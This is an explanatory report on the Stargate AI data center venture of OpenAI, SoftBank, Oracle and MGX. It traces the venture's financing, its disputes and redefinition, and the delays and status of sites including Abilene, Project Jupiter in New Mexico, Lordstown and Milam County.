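# Stargate after the launch: delays, scaled-back plans and SoftBank's data center sites

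## The January 2025 plan and its slow start

Stargate is a plan to spend up to $500 billion by 2029 on data centers for artificial intelligence in the United States. Its backers are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that Masayoshi Son founded and runs; Oracle, an American database and cloud computing company; and MGX, an investment fund in Abu Dhabi. President Donald Trump announced the plan at the White House on January 21, 2025, with Son, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison beside him.

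At first, "Stargate" meant a joint venture, a separate company that the four partners would own together. By July 2025 OpenAI was using the name for its data center projects in general, including ones the joint venture had no part in. Much of the disagreement over whether Stargate is late or early arises because people use the name in these two different senses.

### The launch terms

SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the launch-day statement, described Stargate as "a new company" that would build infrastructure for OpenAI. The partners promised to start deploying $100 billion immediately and to invest $500 billion over four years. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, and Son became chairman. Nvidia, Arm and Microsoft joined as technology partners. The statement included no figure for electric power, though OpenAI has since described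 the January promise as 10 gigawatts.

The partners also did not say how ownership would be divided. The Information, a technology news site, reported two days later that SoftBank and OpenAI would each put in $19 billion and hold 40% of the venture. Oracle and MGX would add about $7 billion each, and the rest would come from outside investors and debt. The four contributions total about $52 billion, roughly half of what the partners had said they would begin deploying immediately.

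SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, was more cautious. On February 12 he told investors that the ownership ratio was still under discussion, according to SoftBank's *FY24Q3 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025). When a caller asked whether the $500 billion was a commitment, Goto replied, "The $500 billion is a plan," and added that any plan might fall short.

On the day of the launch, Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion, according to a later Gizmodo article. Musk named no source for the claim, and Altman denied it. The $100 billion also reportedly included projects that had begun before the launch, so not all of it was new spending. S&P Global (2025) gave the example of a data center already under construction in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle was to operate.

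### Who pays for a data center, and why its size is in gigawatts

A large AI data center usually needs four parties. A developer secures the land and the power connection and puts up the buildings. A lender finances most of this. A tenant signs a long lease, and the rent repays the loan. A fourth party buys the chips, which tend to cost more than the buildings. One company can fill several of these roles.

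The roles at Abilene are divided in the usual way, and the Stargate joint venture holds none of them. A partnership of Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure develops the site, and JPMorgan Chase agreed in May 2025 to lend $2.3 billion for it. Oracle is the tenant and sells the computing power to OpenAI. Oracle was also to buy about $40 billion of Nvidia chips for the site, according to PYMNTS's *Stargate Dials Back Near-Term Goal Amid Disagreement Over Data Center Sites*.

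Lenders care most about the tenant, since an empty data center earns nothing. A developer with a creditworthy main customer, or anchor tenant, can borrow most of what it needs. OpenAI was an awkward anchor tenant in 2025 because it wanted enormous capacity and was losing money. In February, an investor asked Goto whether OpenAI would sign a guarantee to use the data centers and what would happen to the financing if it did not. Goto said the contract had not reached that stage.

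He said SoftBank would raise the debt through project finance, in which lenders rely on the income of one project rather than on the whole of SoftBank, and would divide the financing into layers. Senior loans have first claim on the income and so carry the least risk. Mezzanine loans come next and pay more interest. Preferred equity comes after both, and the owners' ordinary equity takes the first losses. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Can the debt fueling the new wave of AI infrastructure buildouts ever be repaid?* (2025) put the expected mix at about 70% debt and 10% equity, which presumably leaves 20% for the middle layers. Ten percent of $500 billion is $50 billion, very close to the contributions that The Information had reported. If those proportions were right, the partners planned to put in only a small share of the money themselves and depended on lenders for most of it.

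Developers measure these sites by electric power because power limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI has said that a little over 5 GW would run more than 2 million chips. That is about 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including a share of the power for cooling, networking and everything else on the site.

Some of a site's power goes to cooling and electrical conversion instead of the computers. If a campus draws 1 GW and loses a fifth of it this way, it has 0.8 GW of IT power, or 0.8 IT-GW. The partners' 2025 announcements mostly refer to "capacity" without specifying whether this is total power or IT power, so comparisons between sites are rough. The stage of a project matters even more, because a gigawatt may be only announced, contracted by a customer, under construction or running. At the January plan's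 ratio of $500 billion for 10 GW, each gigawatt costs about $50 billion to take from announcement to operation.

### Six months without a deal

In May, Bloomberg reported that uncertainty over Trump's tariffs had held up SoftBank's financing. According to a summary by TipRanks, a stock research site, SoftBank had begun preliminary talks with banks and debt investors but had not closed any deals. Financiers were also worried about a glut of data centers and cheaper AI services. The journalist Jon Keegan, in *SoftBank $100 billion Stargate investment stalled by tariff chaos*, contrasted the delay with Son's promise to Trump at the White House to start deploying the $100 billion immediately.

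The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of the delay on July 21. It reported that, six months after the launch, the new company had not completed a single deal for a data center. The company had dropped its aim of investing $100 billion immediately and now hoped to build one small data center by the end of 2025, probably in Ohio. Fortune (2025) noted that the Journal's sources were anonymous.

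They described a quarrel between the two lead partners over where to build. According to TechRadar's *Open AI's massive Project Stargate is already struggling, may be scaled back*, part of it concerned the use of sites tied to SB Energy, a developer of power plants and data centers that SoftBank controls. This was probably contentious because every site that went to SB Energy would send some of the venture's spending to a SoftBank company. An investor had already asked Goto in February whether SB Energy would get preference in bidding for Stargate work. Goto said it might have a role in power generation but did not answer the question about bidding.

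SoftBank and OpenAI said in a joint statement replying to the Journal that they were making progress in several states and moving quickly. They did not name a signed deal.

### The Oracle agreement

Rather than wait for the joint venture, OpenAI had struck two deals without SoftBank, according to the Journal. One was with Oracle and the other with CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips. Together, the deals would give OpenAI about as much computing power as the partners had promised from Stargate in January.

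On the day the Journal's story appeared, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company expected to exceed the $500 billion commitment. He also warned that its demand was "starting to strain the supply chain," according to the memo as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025). The next day, July 22, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced the larger deal, an agreement with Oracle to develop 4.5 GW of "additional Stargate data center capacity" in the United States. Including Abilene, where the first computers had just begun work, OpenAI counted more than 5 GW "under development." That phrase covers everything from a signed agreement to a finished hall, and nearly all of the 5 GW was still at an early stage in July 2025.

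OpenAI also redefined Stargate as its "overarching AI infrastructure platform," which included its data center partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave as well as foreign investment in American infrastructure. That definition made the Oracle agreement Stargate's biggest success so far, although under the January definition it was a deal made outside the venture, between Oracle, one of its shareholders, and OpenAI, its only intended customer.

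SoftBank had not accepted the new definition. Goto faced the question repeatedly in an August 7 call with investors, transcribed in SoftBank's *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025). He first said that SoftBank viewed the separate business of Oracle and OpenAI as "distinct from Stargate," and that it conceived of the venture as doing everything itself, including the chips. When asked directly about the 4.5 GW later in the call, he softened his position slightly, saying the company had "not yet resolved" whether deals without SoftBank fell within Stargate. So for at least two weeks, the two lead partners publicly disagreed about what their joint project included.

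### What SoftBank conceded in August

That same day, seven months after the launch, SoftBank admitted for the first time that Stargate was behind. Goto said the company needed time "to prepare a model case for Stargate" and expected to begin concrete negotiations over a first site soon, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Concedes Stargate Project With OpenAI Needs More Time* (2025).

Goto explained on the investor call that choosing sites was taking a long time, many parties were involved, and some matters still needed discussion. SoftBank and OpenAI had also each drawn up lists of possible sites, and it took time to agree on which to put first. This is a polite version of what the Journal's anonymous sources had described, and because Goto spoke under his own name, it leaves little doubt that there was a dispute over locations. The evidence for the quarrel over SB Energy's sites still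 comes only from the anonymous sources.

Bloomberg reported in August that the partners had raised no funds toward the $500 billion, and it blamed market uncertainty, American trade policy and doubts about the value of AI hardware. But SoftBank's accounts for April to June included an investment of ¥96.3 billion, about $650 million at the time and well under 1% of the $100 billion. Goto confirmed that the money had gone mainly to Stargate. Bloomberg's report could still be right if it meant money from outsiders. Goto called the investment a relatively small amount meant to get the project started, and would not give Stargate's exact share or say how many data centers it had paid for.

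He said he was not worried about OpenAI's other suppliers, because OpenAI's needs were so large that only a combination of SoftBank's data centers and other companies' could meet them. He may well have been sincere, but any other answer would have been awkward for a company about to invest another $22.5 billion in OpenAI. Two weeks later, Axios (2025) described the venture as behind schedule both operationally and financially.

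### Five sites and a claim to be early

On September 23, 2025, the partners gathered in Abilene to announce five more sites. Fortune (2025) called the event a media spectacle staged to counter critics. The companies said in a joint statement (SoftBank, 2025) that they had reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states.

Oracle was to develop three of the sites: Shackelford County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, and one in the Midwest, which OpenAI (2025) placed in Wisconsin a month later. Together with a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene, these could deliver over 5.5 GW. The other two sites, on SoftBank's side of the partnership, were Lordstown in Ohio, where SoftBank had broken ground, and Milam County in Texas, where SB Energy would provide the power infrastructure. These two could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months.

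The companies put the total at nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, counting Abilene and the CoreWeave projects. But the Oracle and SoftBank figures already add up to 7 GW without Abilene's first 800 megawatts or anything from CoreWeave, so some capacity must overlap or the partners must have counted it in more than one way. The companies also now described the July agreement with Oracle as covering "up to" 4.5 GW and valued it at more than $300 billion over five years, equal to about three quarters of the $400 billion total.

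The partners then claimed to be ahead of schedule. Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) set this claim beside Goto's admission of the month before. The two statements are compatible only because the measure of progress had changed twice. In January the partners had promised to *invest* $500 billion over four years. In September they expected to have *secured* the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of 2025, which meant signing agreements and choosing land. The September claim also treated Stargate as OpenAI's platform. SoftBank's two sites made up little more than a fifth of the planned capacity, and most of the rest came from Oracle, through the agreement that Goto had declined to count. SoftBank accepted the definition it had resisted in August when it put its name to a statement that called Stargate "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure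 platform."

OpenAI also missed the new target, according to The Information. By the end of 2025, it had not secured 10 GW through Oracle and SoftBank and had turned to Amazon, Google and the chipmakers AMD and Cerebras to meet its needs.

### What became of the joint venture

The Information published that finding in February 2026 as part of a longer investigation into the venture, based on three unnamed sources. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls* summarizes the investigation, which found that the joint venture had hired no staff and was developing no data centers more than a year after the launch. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what and how to structure the company. All three partners declined to comment. In a follow-up, The Information (2026) reported an industry joke, also told inside OpenAI, that Stargate was less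 a master plan than a "vibe."

According to the same investigation, OpenAI tried to build its own data centers in 2025 but could not borrow the money, because lenders balked at billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business. OpenAI then went back to its partners one at a time. It agreed to an arrangement with Oracle in which, as Sherwood News describes it, Oracle borrows the money and OpenAI leases the capacity. The two companies share the cost of delays and overruns, as well as any savings. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave a more flattering explanation at Davos, saying the company chose to work through partners to protect its balance sheet. The two explanations could both be true, since a company that cannot borrow on good terms has good reason to prefer a partner that can.

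In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture in favor of large bilateral deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers in favor of more flexible deals*. The strongest statements again came from unnamed people. But OpenAI itself told the newspaper that Stargate was an "umbrella for our compute strategy," which comes close to conceding the point, since a strategy can carry that name without a joint venture behind it. OpenAI's executives maintained that they still aimed to build more computing capacity, according to Newsquawk's *OpenAI's USD 500bln "Stargate" plan to secure computing power is being reworked*.

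None of this means the venture was formally dissolved. The partners had registered Stargate LLC in Delaware, and the 2026 reports describe it as idle. Goto said some money went toward Stargate in 2025 but never said which legal entity received it. The claim that the venture had no employees comes from anonymous sources. It is consistent with Bloomberg's May 2025 report that SoftBank was building a Stargate team, because those people would have worked for SoftBank.

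The evidence on sites is firmer, because the contracts OpenAI announced bypass the venture. Oracle's sites are covered by its own dealings with OpenAI. For Milam County, OpenAI and SoftBank reached a compromise in which SB Energy develops and owns the campus, while OpenAI controls the design and signs the long lease. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with SB Energy that included a 1.2 GW lease. OpenAI and SoftBank also invested $1 billion in SB Energy.

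## Abilene and the Oracle and overseas sites that followed

Stargate's oldest and most complete campus is in Abilene, in West Texas, on land where developers first planned to mine cryptocurrency. Crusoe began work there in June 2024, seven months before the White House announcement. Oracle leases the buildings and runs Nvidia chips in them for OpenAI.

### Building Abilene

The first phase consisted of two buildings with a little over 200 megawatts (MW) of power. In March 2025 Crusoe started building six more, which would bring the campus to eight buildings and 1.2 GW (Crusoe, 2025). Each building can hold up to 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and supplies about 103 MW to its IT equipment, or about 824 MW across all eight.

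Accounts of the financing differ partly because there were two rounds. The $2.3 billion JPMorgan loan paid for the first phase only. It accompanied a $3.4 billion joint venture between Crusoe and funds run by Blue Owl, an investment firm, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. The developers raised $11.6 billion in debt and equity for the second phase, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. This included a $7.1 billion construction loan from a JPMorgan-led group of banks, as CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project* reported.

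The two rounds total $15 billion, which matches the developers' figure for the whole project. The developers borrowed $9.4 billion of this, or about 63%. Sacra, a research firm, puts the debt at $9.6 billion and Oracle's lease at 15 years. The $15 billion doesn't cover chips, which Oracle pays for.

The campus draws mainly on the regional grid but also has its own gas plant, which Oracle has called a backup. The plant's capacity is listed as 300 MW in the lawyers' notice, 350 MW by the Associated Press, and 360 MW in the permit application. Crusoe applied for that permit five months before the Stargate announcement and received it six days after the announcement, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe chose turbines derived from jet engines because the wait for the larger turbines that power companies normally use was up to seven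 years.

Generating power on site is expensive. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, quotes Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, as saying the company's cost is $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants, compared with a typical $9–11 billion for a data center without chips. The real gap may be smaller, because the two figures may not use the same measure of power. Lochmiller was probably counting IT power, since Abilene's $15 billion works out to $18.2 billion per gigawatt of IT power but $12.5 billion per gigawatt of total power.

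### Promised and actual dates

Crusoe promised power for the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and for the other six in mid-2026. It gave the mid-2026 date several times, starting with the March 2025 announcement in insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025). The best record of what happened next is Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, part of a directory that the research group compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements.

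| Buildings | Promised | Running | Evidence for the running date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power by mid-2025 | Late September 2025 | Crusoe's announcement and satellite images |
| 2 | Power by mid-2025 | About December 24, 2025 | State filing and satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | Mid-2026 (March 2026 in building permits) | About May 23, 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 | By September 10, 2026 | Oracle's statement to investors |
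| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026 | About November 1, 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

Crusoe says it "energized" the first two buildings, meaning they had electricity, in under a year. Oracle then needed months more to install and connect tens of thousands of chips.

Satellite images can mislead for the same reason. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI counted four buildings as running because they looked finished from above. Days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, the capacity of only two buildings, and Epoch AI pushed its dates later, according to its *Changelog*. Even the revised date for buildings 3 and 4 is uncertain, because Cleanview concluded from a Crusoe press release that they were still not online in June.

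On September 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. It gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI lists 824 MW as running, so 206 MW of that figure is based on an estimate. If the estimate is right, Crusoe and Oracle finished the campus about four months after the original target.

The companies were slow to admit the delay. On March 10, 2026, Oracle said that the site was on schedule and that any claim of a delay to its planned capacity was inaccurate. Less than three weeks later, Crusoe (2026) put completion at the end of 2026. A four-month delay is still short for a project of this size, but a rival brought capacity online faster. Amazon started a campus for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time and connected it to the grid. That campus passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about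 a fifth as much running, according to Cleanview. The Information reported that problems with power and cooling equipment had also taken Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter.

### The enlargement that OpenAI turned down

In September 2025 the partners mentioned a possible 600 MW expansion next to the campus. On March 6, 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* that the two companies had dropped it after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs.

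The Information gave another reason. Power for the new buildings would not be ready for about a year, and by then Nvidia would be selling Rubin, the successor to the Blackwell chips at Abilene. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* argues that OpenAI would have been paying for chips that were a generation old before the buildings opened. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a building that opens in 2027 can take 2027's chips, though it would need a different design. Crusoe later planned buildings in the same area with 336 MW of IT power each, more than three times as much as the originals, to hold the denser racks of newer chips.

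Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, confirmed the decision, writing that the company had considered expanding the site further but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations." Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect" and said it had completed the leasing for its 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI. Tom's Hardware points out that Oracle's response left unclear whether the two companies had dropped the expansion lease. Shareholders were already suing Oracle over what it had disclosed about its building program, which may explain why it objected so strongly to a report that OpenAI had largely confirmed.

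Crusoe then needed a tenant. Nvidia reportedly paid it a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about leasing it, to keep out chips from its competitor AMD, but no deal with Meta followed. On March 27 Crusoe announced that Microsoft, once OpenAI's only cloud provider, would be the tenant of a 900 MW site with two buildings and its own power plant. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, presents the move as a sign of how distant Microsoft and OpenAI have become. Crusoe expects to power the first building in mid-2027, a little later than The Information's estimate that electricity was about a year away.

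OpenAI gave up only the planned expansion at Abilene, though some news reports wrongly described the data center as "canceled." Oracle had already leased all eight original buildings, and the banks had lent against that lease. Canceling any of them would have reduced capacity that was contracted and partly built, and left Oracle paying rent on space its customer did not want. The expansion had been announced but had no signed lease, and OpenAI could still take the same amount of capacity elsewhere under the 4.5 GW agreement. Both companies said their overall $300 billion deal was on track, according to Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns*. The decision does make the September 2025 total of nearly 7 GW less reliable, because the partners had counted the expansion's 600 MW toward it.

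### Project Jupiter and the missing gas

Oracle's largest planned site is in much more serious trouble than Abilene. Project Jupiter is a campus of four large buildings in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, near the Mexican border. Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing it, and Oracle will lease it for 18 years with OpenAI as the final customer, according to Cleanview. Construction began in the autumn of 2025. Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) reported that about 20 banks agreed that November to lend roughly $18 billion.

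Unlike Abilene, Jupiter has no announced plan to connect to the grid. The developers first intended to run it on gas turbines and diesel generators. In April 2026, Oracle replaced these with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy (Oracle, 2026). Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, which causes less local air pollution than burning it. They still need a constant supply of gas, and the site has no pipeline.

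The proposed Green Chile pipeline is only about 27 kilometers long, but it would join the existing network on state land. New Mexico's land commissioner has refused the route twice, citing water use and emissions. In August, Transwestern, the pipeline company, moved the expected opening from August 15, 2026, to February 1, 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).

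SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers, expects a much longer delay. In July it estimated that the gas problem could cost one to two years, and it has since put the site's opening in 2029. The Russian technology site ServerNews, in ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), summarizes the firm's case, which is that every way around the refusal has failed or is too small:

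- Transwestern sought fast-track approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate pipelines. Objections blocked it, and a full review takes 18 to 24 months.
- Some pipelines within a single state are exempt from federal approval. Transwestern conceded that Green Chile does not qualify.
- The pipeline could go around the state land. But Transwestern's preferred detour was turned down, a landowner on another refused access, and nobody has surveyed or costed the last one.
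- Trucks could bring liquefied gas. Each 100 MW would take about 55 tankers a day, and SemiAnalysis thinks 200 MW is the most that trucks could support.

At that rate the whole campus would need about 1,350 tankers a day, so trucks could at best start up a small part of it. A full federal review begun in mid-2026 would end between late 2027 and mid-2028, leaving the developers little time to lay the pipe and start the fuel cells before the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis's date looks more realistic than Oracle's unless the state reverses its position or the developers find a usable route on private land.

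Jupiter also needs a state air quality permit. The campus would emit a projected 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about twice as much as the city of Albuquerque (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). Opponents took the case to the New Mexico Supreme Court, which put the permit process on hold. The court refused to let part of the process resume, Bowling reported on September 1 (2026, *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*). On September 17, it rejected two challenges and unanimously lifted the hold (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*).

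That victory did not bring a permit. In October, state officials' emails showed that new modeling had doubled some pollution estimates for the fuel cell plant (Searchlight New Mexico, *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions*, 2026). The public hearing, originally set for October 19, had still not taken place in early November, when the state and the developers jointly asked to postpone it. This was the developers' first request for a delay, according to Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026), and the buildings they had put up still had no power.

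In September, Oracle had already sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company from its obligations because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that Oracle wanted the right to put off payments if the campus missed its 2028 opening date, and was not trying to leave the lease. Oracle said that Jupiter remained on schedule, and Blue Owl, whose subsidiary is building the campus, said that the notice did not change the financial commitments. Both statements can be true, because Oracle was guarding against a delay that had not yet happened. Still, the notice suggests that Oracle was not confident the campus would open on time.

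Investors had doubts too. In September, the $18 billion loan was trading at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Buyers were demanding that discount to take on the risk, and applied to the whole loan it would be a paper loss of $1.6–2 billion. The article gives Jupiter's size as 4.5 GW, apparently confusing it with the wider Oracle agreement, so the loan price it reports may also be unreliable.

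Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists no running capacity and projects 1,750 MW of IT power at the end of 2028. Its satellite images from June show structural work on the main buildings but no finished roofs. Construction has continued even though the gas supply is unsettled, so the developers could end up with finished buildings they cannot power.

### The other sites

Oracle's other three American sites are at an earlier stage than Abilene but have fewer known obstacles than Jupiter. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that in April all three were under construction and none had running capacity. The developer Vantage is building two of them, in Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin. It has ordered more than 670 gas engines to generate 2.58 GW on site at Shackelford. The Wisconsin campus and the third site, in Michigan, will use the grid.

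Vantage's two campuses share a $38 billion financing, and loans this large are difficult for banks. Project Finance International's *DC deals go short* reports that some lenders worry data centers will take up their entire loan books, and that those trying to sell the loans on are finding buyers reluctant. The discount on Jupiter's loan may therefore be partly due to an excess of data center debt in the market, as well as the missing pipeline.

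| Site | Announced as Stargate | Planned size | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | September 2025 | 1.4 IT-GW, about 2 GW in total | Under construction; first building due in late 2026, last estimated for November 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | September 2025, as an unnamed Midwestern site | 1.3 GW | Foundations under way in February 2026; completion projected for late 2028 |
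| Saline Township, Michigan | October 2025 | 1.4 GW | Foundations under way in March 2026; contractor announced groundbreaking in June |
| Abu Dhabi, UAE | May 2025 | 1 GW, within a planned 5 GW campus | Under construction; first 200 MW promised for 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | July 2025 | 230 MW, with a possible 290 MW more | Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent capacity once meant for OpenAI |
| Britain | September 2025 | 8,000 chips at first, possibly 31,000 | OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation |
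| Patagonia, Argentina | October 2025 | Up to 500 MW | Letter of intent only; no application for state investment incentives by May 2026 |

Walbridge, the contractor for the Michigan site, valued the project at $16 billion, according to *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026). The June groundbreaking ceremony came months after satellite images showed foundation work, so such ceremonies are a poor guide to when construction starts.

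The overseas projects are much less advanced as a group. OpenAI has stepped back from the British and Norwegian sites, and the Argentine project never got beyond a letter of intent. Of the four, only the Abu Dhabi campus, which the Emirati company G42 is building, has large-scale construction for OpenAI.

### A smaller spending target

OpenAI also lowered its planned spending on computing power. In November 2025 Altman had spoken of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but in February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. OpenAI linked the new figure more closely to its revenue, which it projected at more than $280 billion in 2030. Investors had worried that its plans were too large for the revenue they might bring in.

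The report came two weeks before news that OpenAI had turned down the Abilene expansion. The timing fits Bloomberg's account of the company's changing needs, though there is no direct evidence that one decision led to the other.

The two targets also cover different periods, which makes the cut look larger than it was. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, while $600 billion from 2026 to 2030 is $120 billion a year. On that basis, OpenAI cut its planned annual spending by about a third, although the total fell by more than half.

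## SoftBank's first sites: Lordstown and Texas

SoftBank's side of the partnership contributed two of the sites announced in September 2025. The site in Milam County, in central Texas, is a large data center campus under construction. The site in Lordstown, a village in northeastern Ohio, is a factory that SoftBank is converting to make equipment for data centers elsewhere. The plans the village approved include only one data center, which would serve as a showroom.

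### A factory in Lordstown

General Motors built cars in Lordstown until 2019. The plant then passed to Lordstown Motors, a startup that hoped to make electric pickup trucks, and in 2022 to Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. In the summer of 2025 Foxconn sold it for $375 million to a Delaware company, Crescent Dune LLC. Neither side would say who was behind the purchase, but Gülen (2025) reported that Bloomberg had identified the buyer as SoftBank. The Business Journal, a local newspaper, later described Crescent Dune as a SoftBank affiliate. Foxconn stayed on as a contract manufacturer, and its chairman, Young Liu, said the two companies would set up a joint venture for the work, according to the local television station WFMJ.

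The Stargate partners said on September 23 that SoftBank had broken ground in Lordstown on an "advanced data center design" and expected to have it running in 2026. The Business Journal took this to mean that the old plant would probably open as an AI data center that year.

Foxconn had presented different plans to the village a week earlier. The transcript of a September 16 meeting of the Lordstown Village Planning Commission (2025) describes three additions to the factory, totaling about 1.1 million square feet, for making AI server components. A separate building of 145,337 square feet would hold a "mini data center showroom." When a resident, Laurie Czoka, asked whether the company might ever use it as a working data center, Shane Brown, Foxconn's head of manufacturing in North America, said it would not. He said the building was for engineering, design and showing customers the modular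 data centers that Foxconn would install elsewhere. The commission approved the plan that evening. The day after the Stargate announcement, Mayor Jackie Woodward said that an operating data center was not part of the plans, according to The Vindicator (2025), the newspaper in nearby Youngstown.

The two accounts are compatible if the partners meant only that SoftBank was building a prototype of a new design. But they listed Lordstown among five new data center sites and counted it toward nearly 7 GW of planned capacity, which was misleading for a showroom.

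The staffing plans are also more consistent with a factory than a data center. Foxconn told the village that employment would rise from 458 to about 3,000. Another developer, which wanted to build a $3.6 billion data center in Lordstown, expected to employ 120 people.

In November 2025 The Information reported that SoftBank would spend up to $3 billion to equip the plant to make modular data centers, which are built in a factory and connected on site, for Milam County and other locations. According to the broadcaster KFGO's account of that story, production was to start in early 2026, and the factory would include a small working data center as a demonstration model.

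The expansion is running late. The 2025 plan called for construction to start that September and last until at least February 2027. In October 2026 Crescent Dune was still planning to expand the building "next year," according to The Vindicator's *Lordstown council approves waterline extension, traffic signal agreement* (2026). The company had just agreed to pay for a water connection and new traffic signals. Representatives of SoftBank and a company called Sky Vault had told the council that steel shipping containers would travel by sea from Asia to California, then by truck to Lordstown. Workers there will presumably fit them out, since a county commissioner had earlier said the plant would make components to go inside shipping containers.

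### The village's moratorium

Many Lordstown residents do not want data centers, mainly because of the noise and the demand for electricity and water. In October 2025 the village council began considering a ban. The draft exempted SoftBank's factory, according to a summary in Particle.news' *Lordstown Advances Data Center Ban to Final Reading After Second Hearing*. The council passed the ban 6–0 on November 3, to applause (Coupland, 2025, *Lordstown votes to ban data centers*). The ban most threatened a $3.6 billion project from Bristolville 25 Developer.

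The ban lasted about a month. The village's lawyer, Matt Ries, advised the council to repeal it and consider a temporary halt instead, and the council passed a 180-day moratorium on January 5, 2026. In June, according to The Vindicator's *Lordstown extends data center moratorium* (2026), the council added another 180 days from July 5, which extends the moratorium to about January 1, 2027.

Bristolville sued, arguing that it had started its application before the moratorium. In October the Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the village. Ries then recommended extending the moratorium into 2027 so the village could finish its zoning rules, as The Vindicator's *Lordstown officials hail court decision on data centers* (2026) reported. Woodward stressed that the ruling covered one case and did not mean Lordstown would never have a data center.

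SoftBank can still make data center equipment, and the village approved the showroom before the moratorium began. But some of the company's plans have changed since then, and in October Woodward said Ries would check whether the 2025 permit was still valid. The moratorium might apply to the showroom if SoftBank has to apply again, and it would almost certainly apply to any application for a full-size data center.

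### Whether Lordstown has a data center at all

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* (2026) classifies the site as a data center under construction. It lists nothing running in August 2026 but projects 214 MW of IT power by March 2027. Epoch AI based this projection on the partners' forecast that Lordstown and Milam County together could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, subtracting Milam County's 1.2 GW and assigning the remaining 300 MW to Lordstown. The projection is therefore not evidence that the forecast was right, and it conflicts with what Foxconn told the village.

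The satellite images show that workers cleared a parking lot and a solar array at the front of the site in October 2025, and that a building there had most of its roof by the end of July 2026. The building is probably the showroom, which the planning records place beside that solar array. But The Vindicator's October report gave a tentative construction start of late 2026 or early 2027, which may refer to the factory additions.

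Lordstown also seems to be missing from SB Energy's plans. In *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center*, Haaland (2026) found three data center campuses in the prospectus that SB Energy filed for a share sale on August 31, 2026. They are in Milam County, Pike County in southern Ohio, and Austin, where the campus is called Cosmos. SB Energy's online list of data centers leaves out Lordstown too. These omissions agree with the village's records, but they don't rule out a data center at Lordstown, because Crescent Dune owns the plant and SoftBank could build one there without SB Energy.

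### The Milam County lease

OpenAI signed its 1.2 GW lease on the Milam County campus in January 2026. At the same time, OpenAI and SoftBank each agreed to invest $500 million in SB Energy, which is building the campus to OpenAI's design. SoftBank's lawyers, Morrison Foerster, describe the partnership as "non-exclusive," so OpenAI can still hire other developers and SB Energy can take other tenants.

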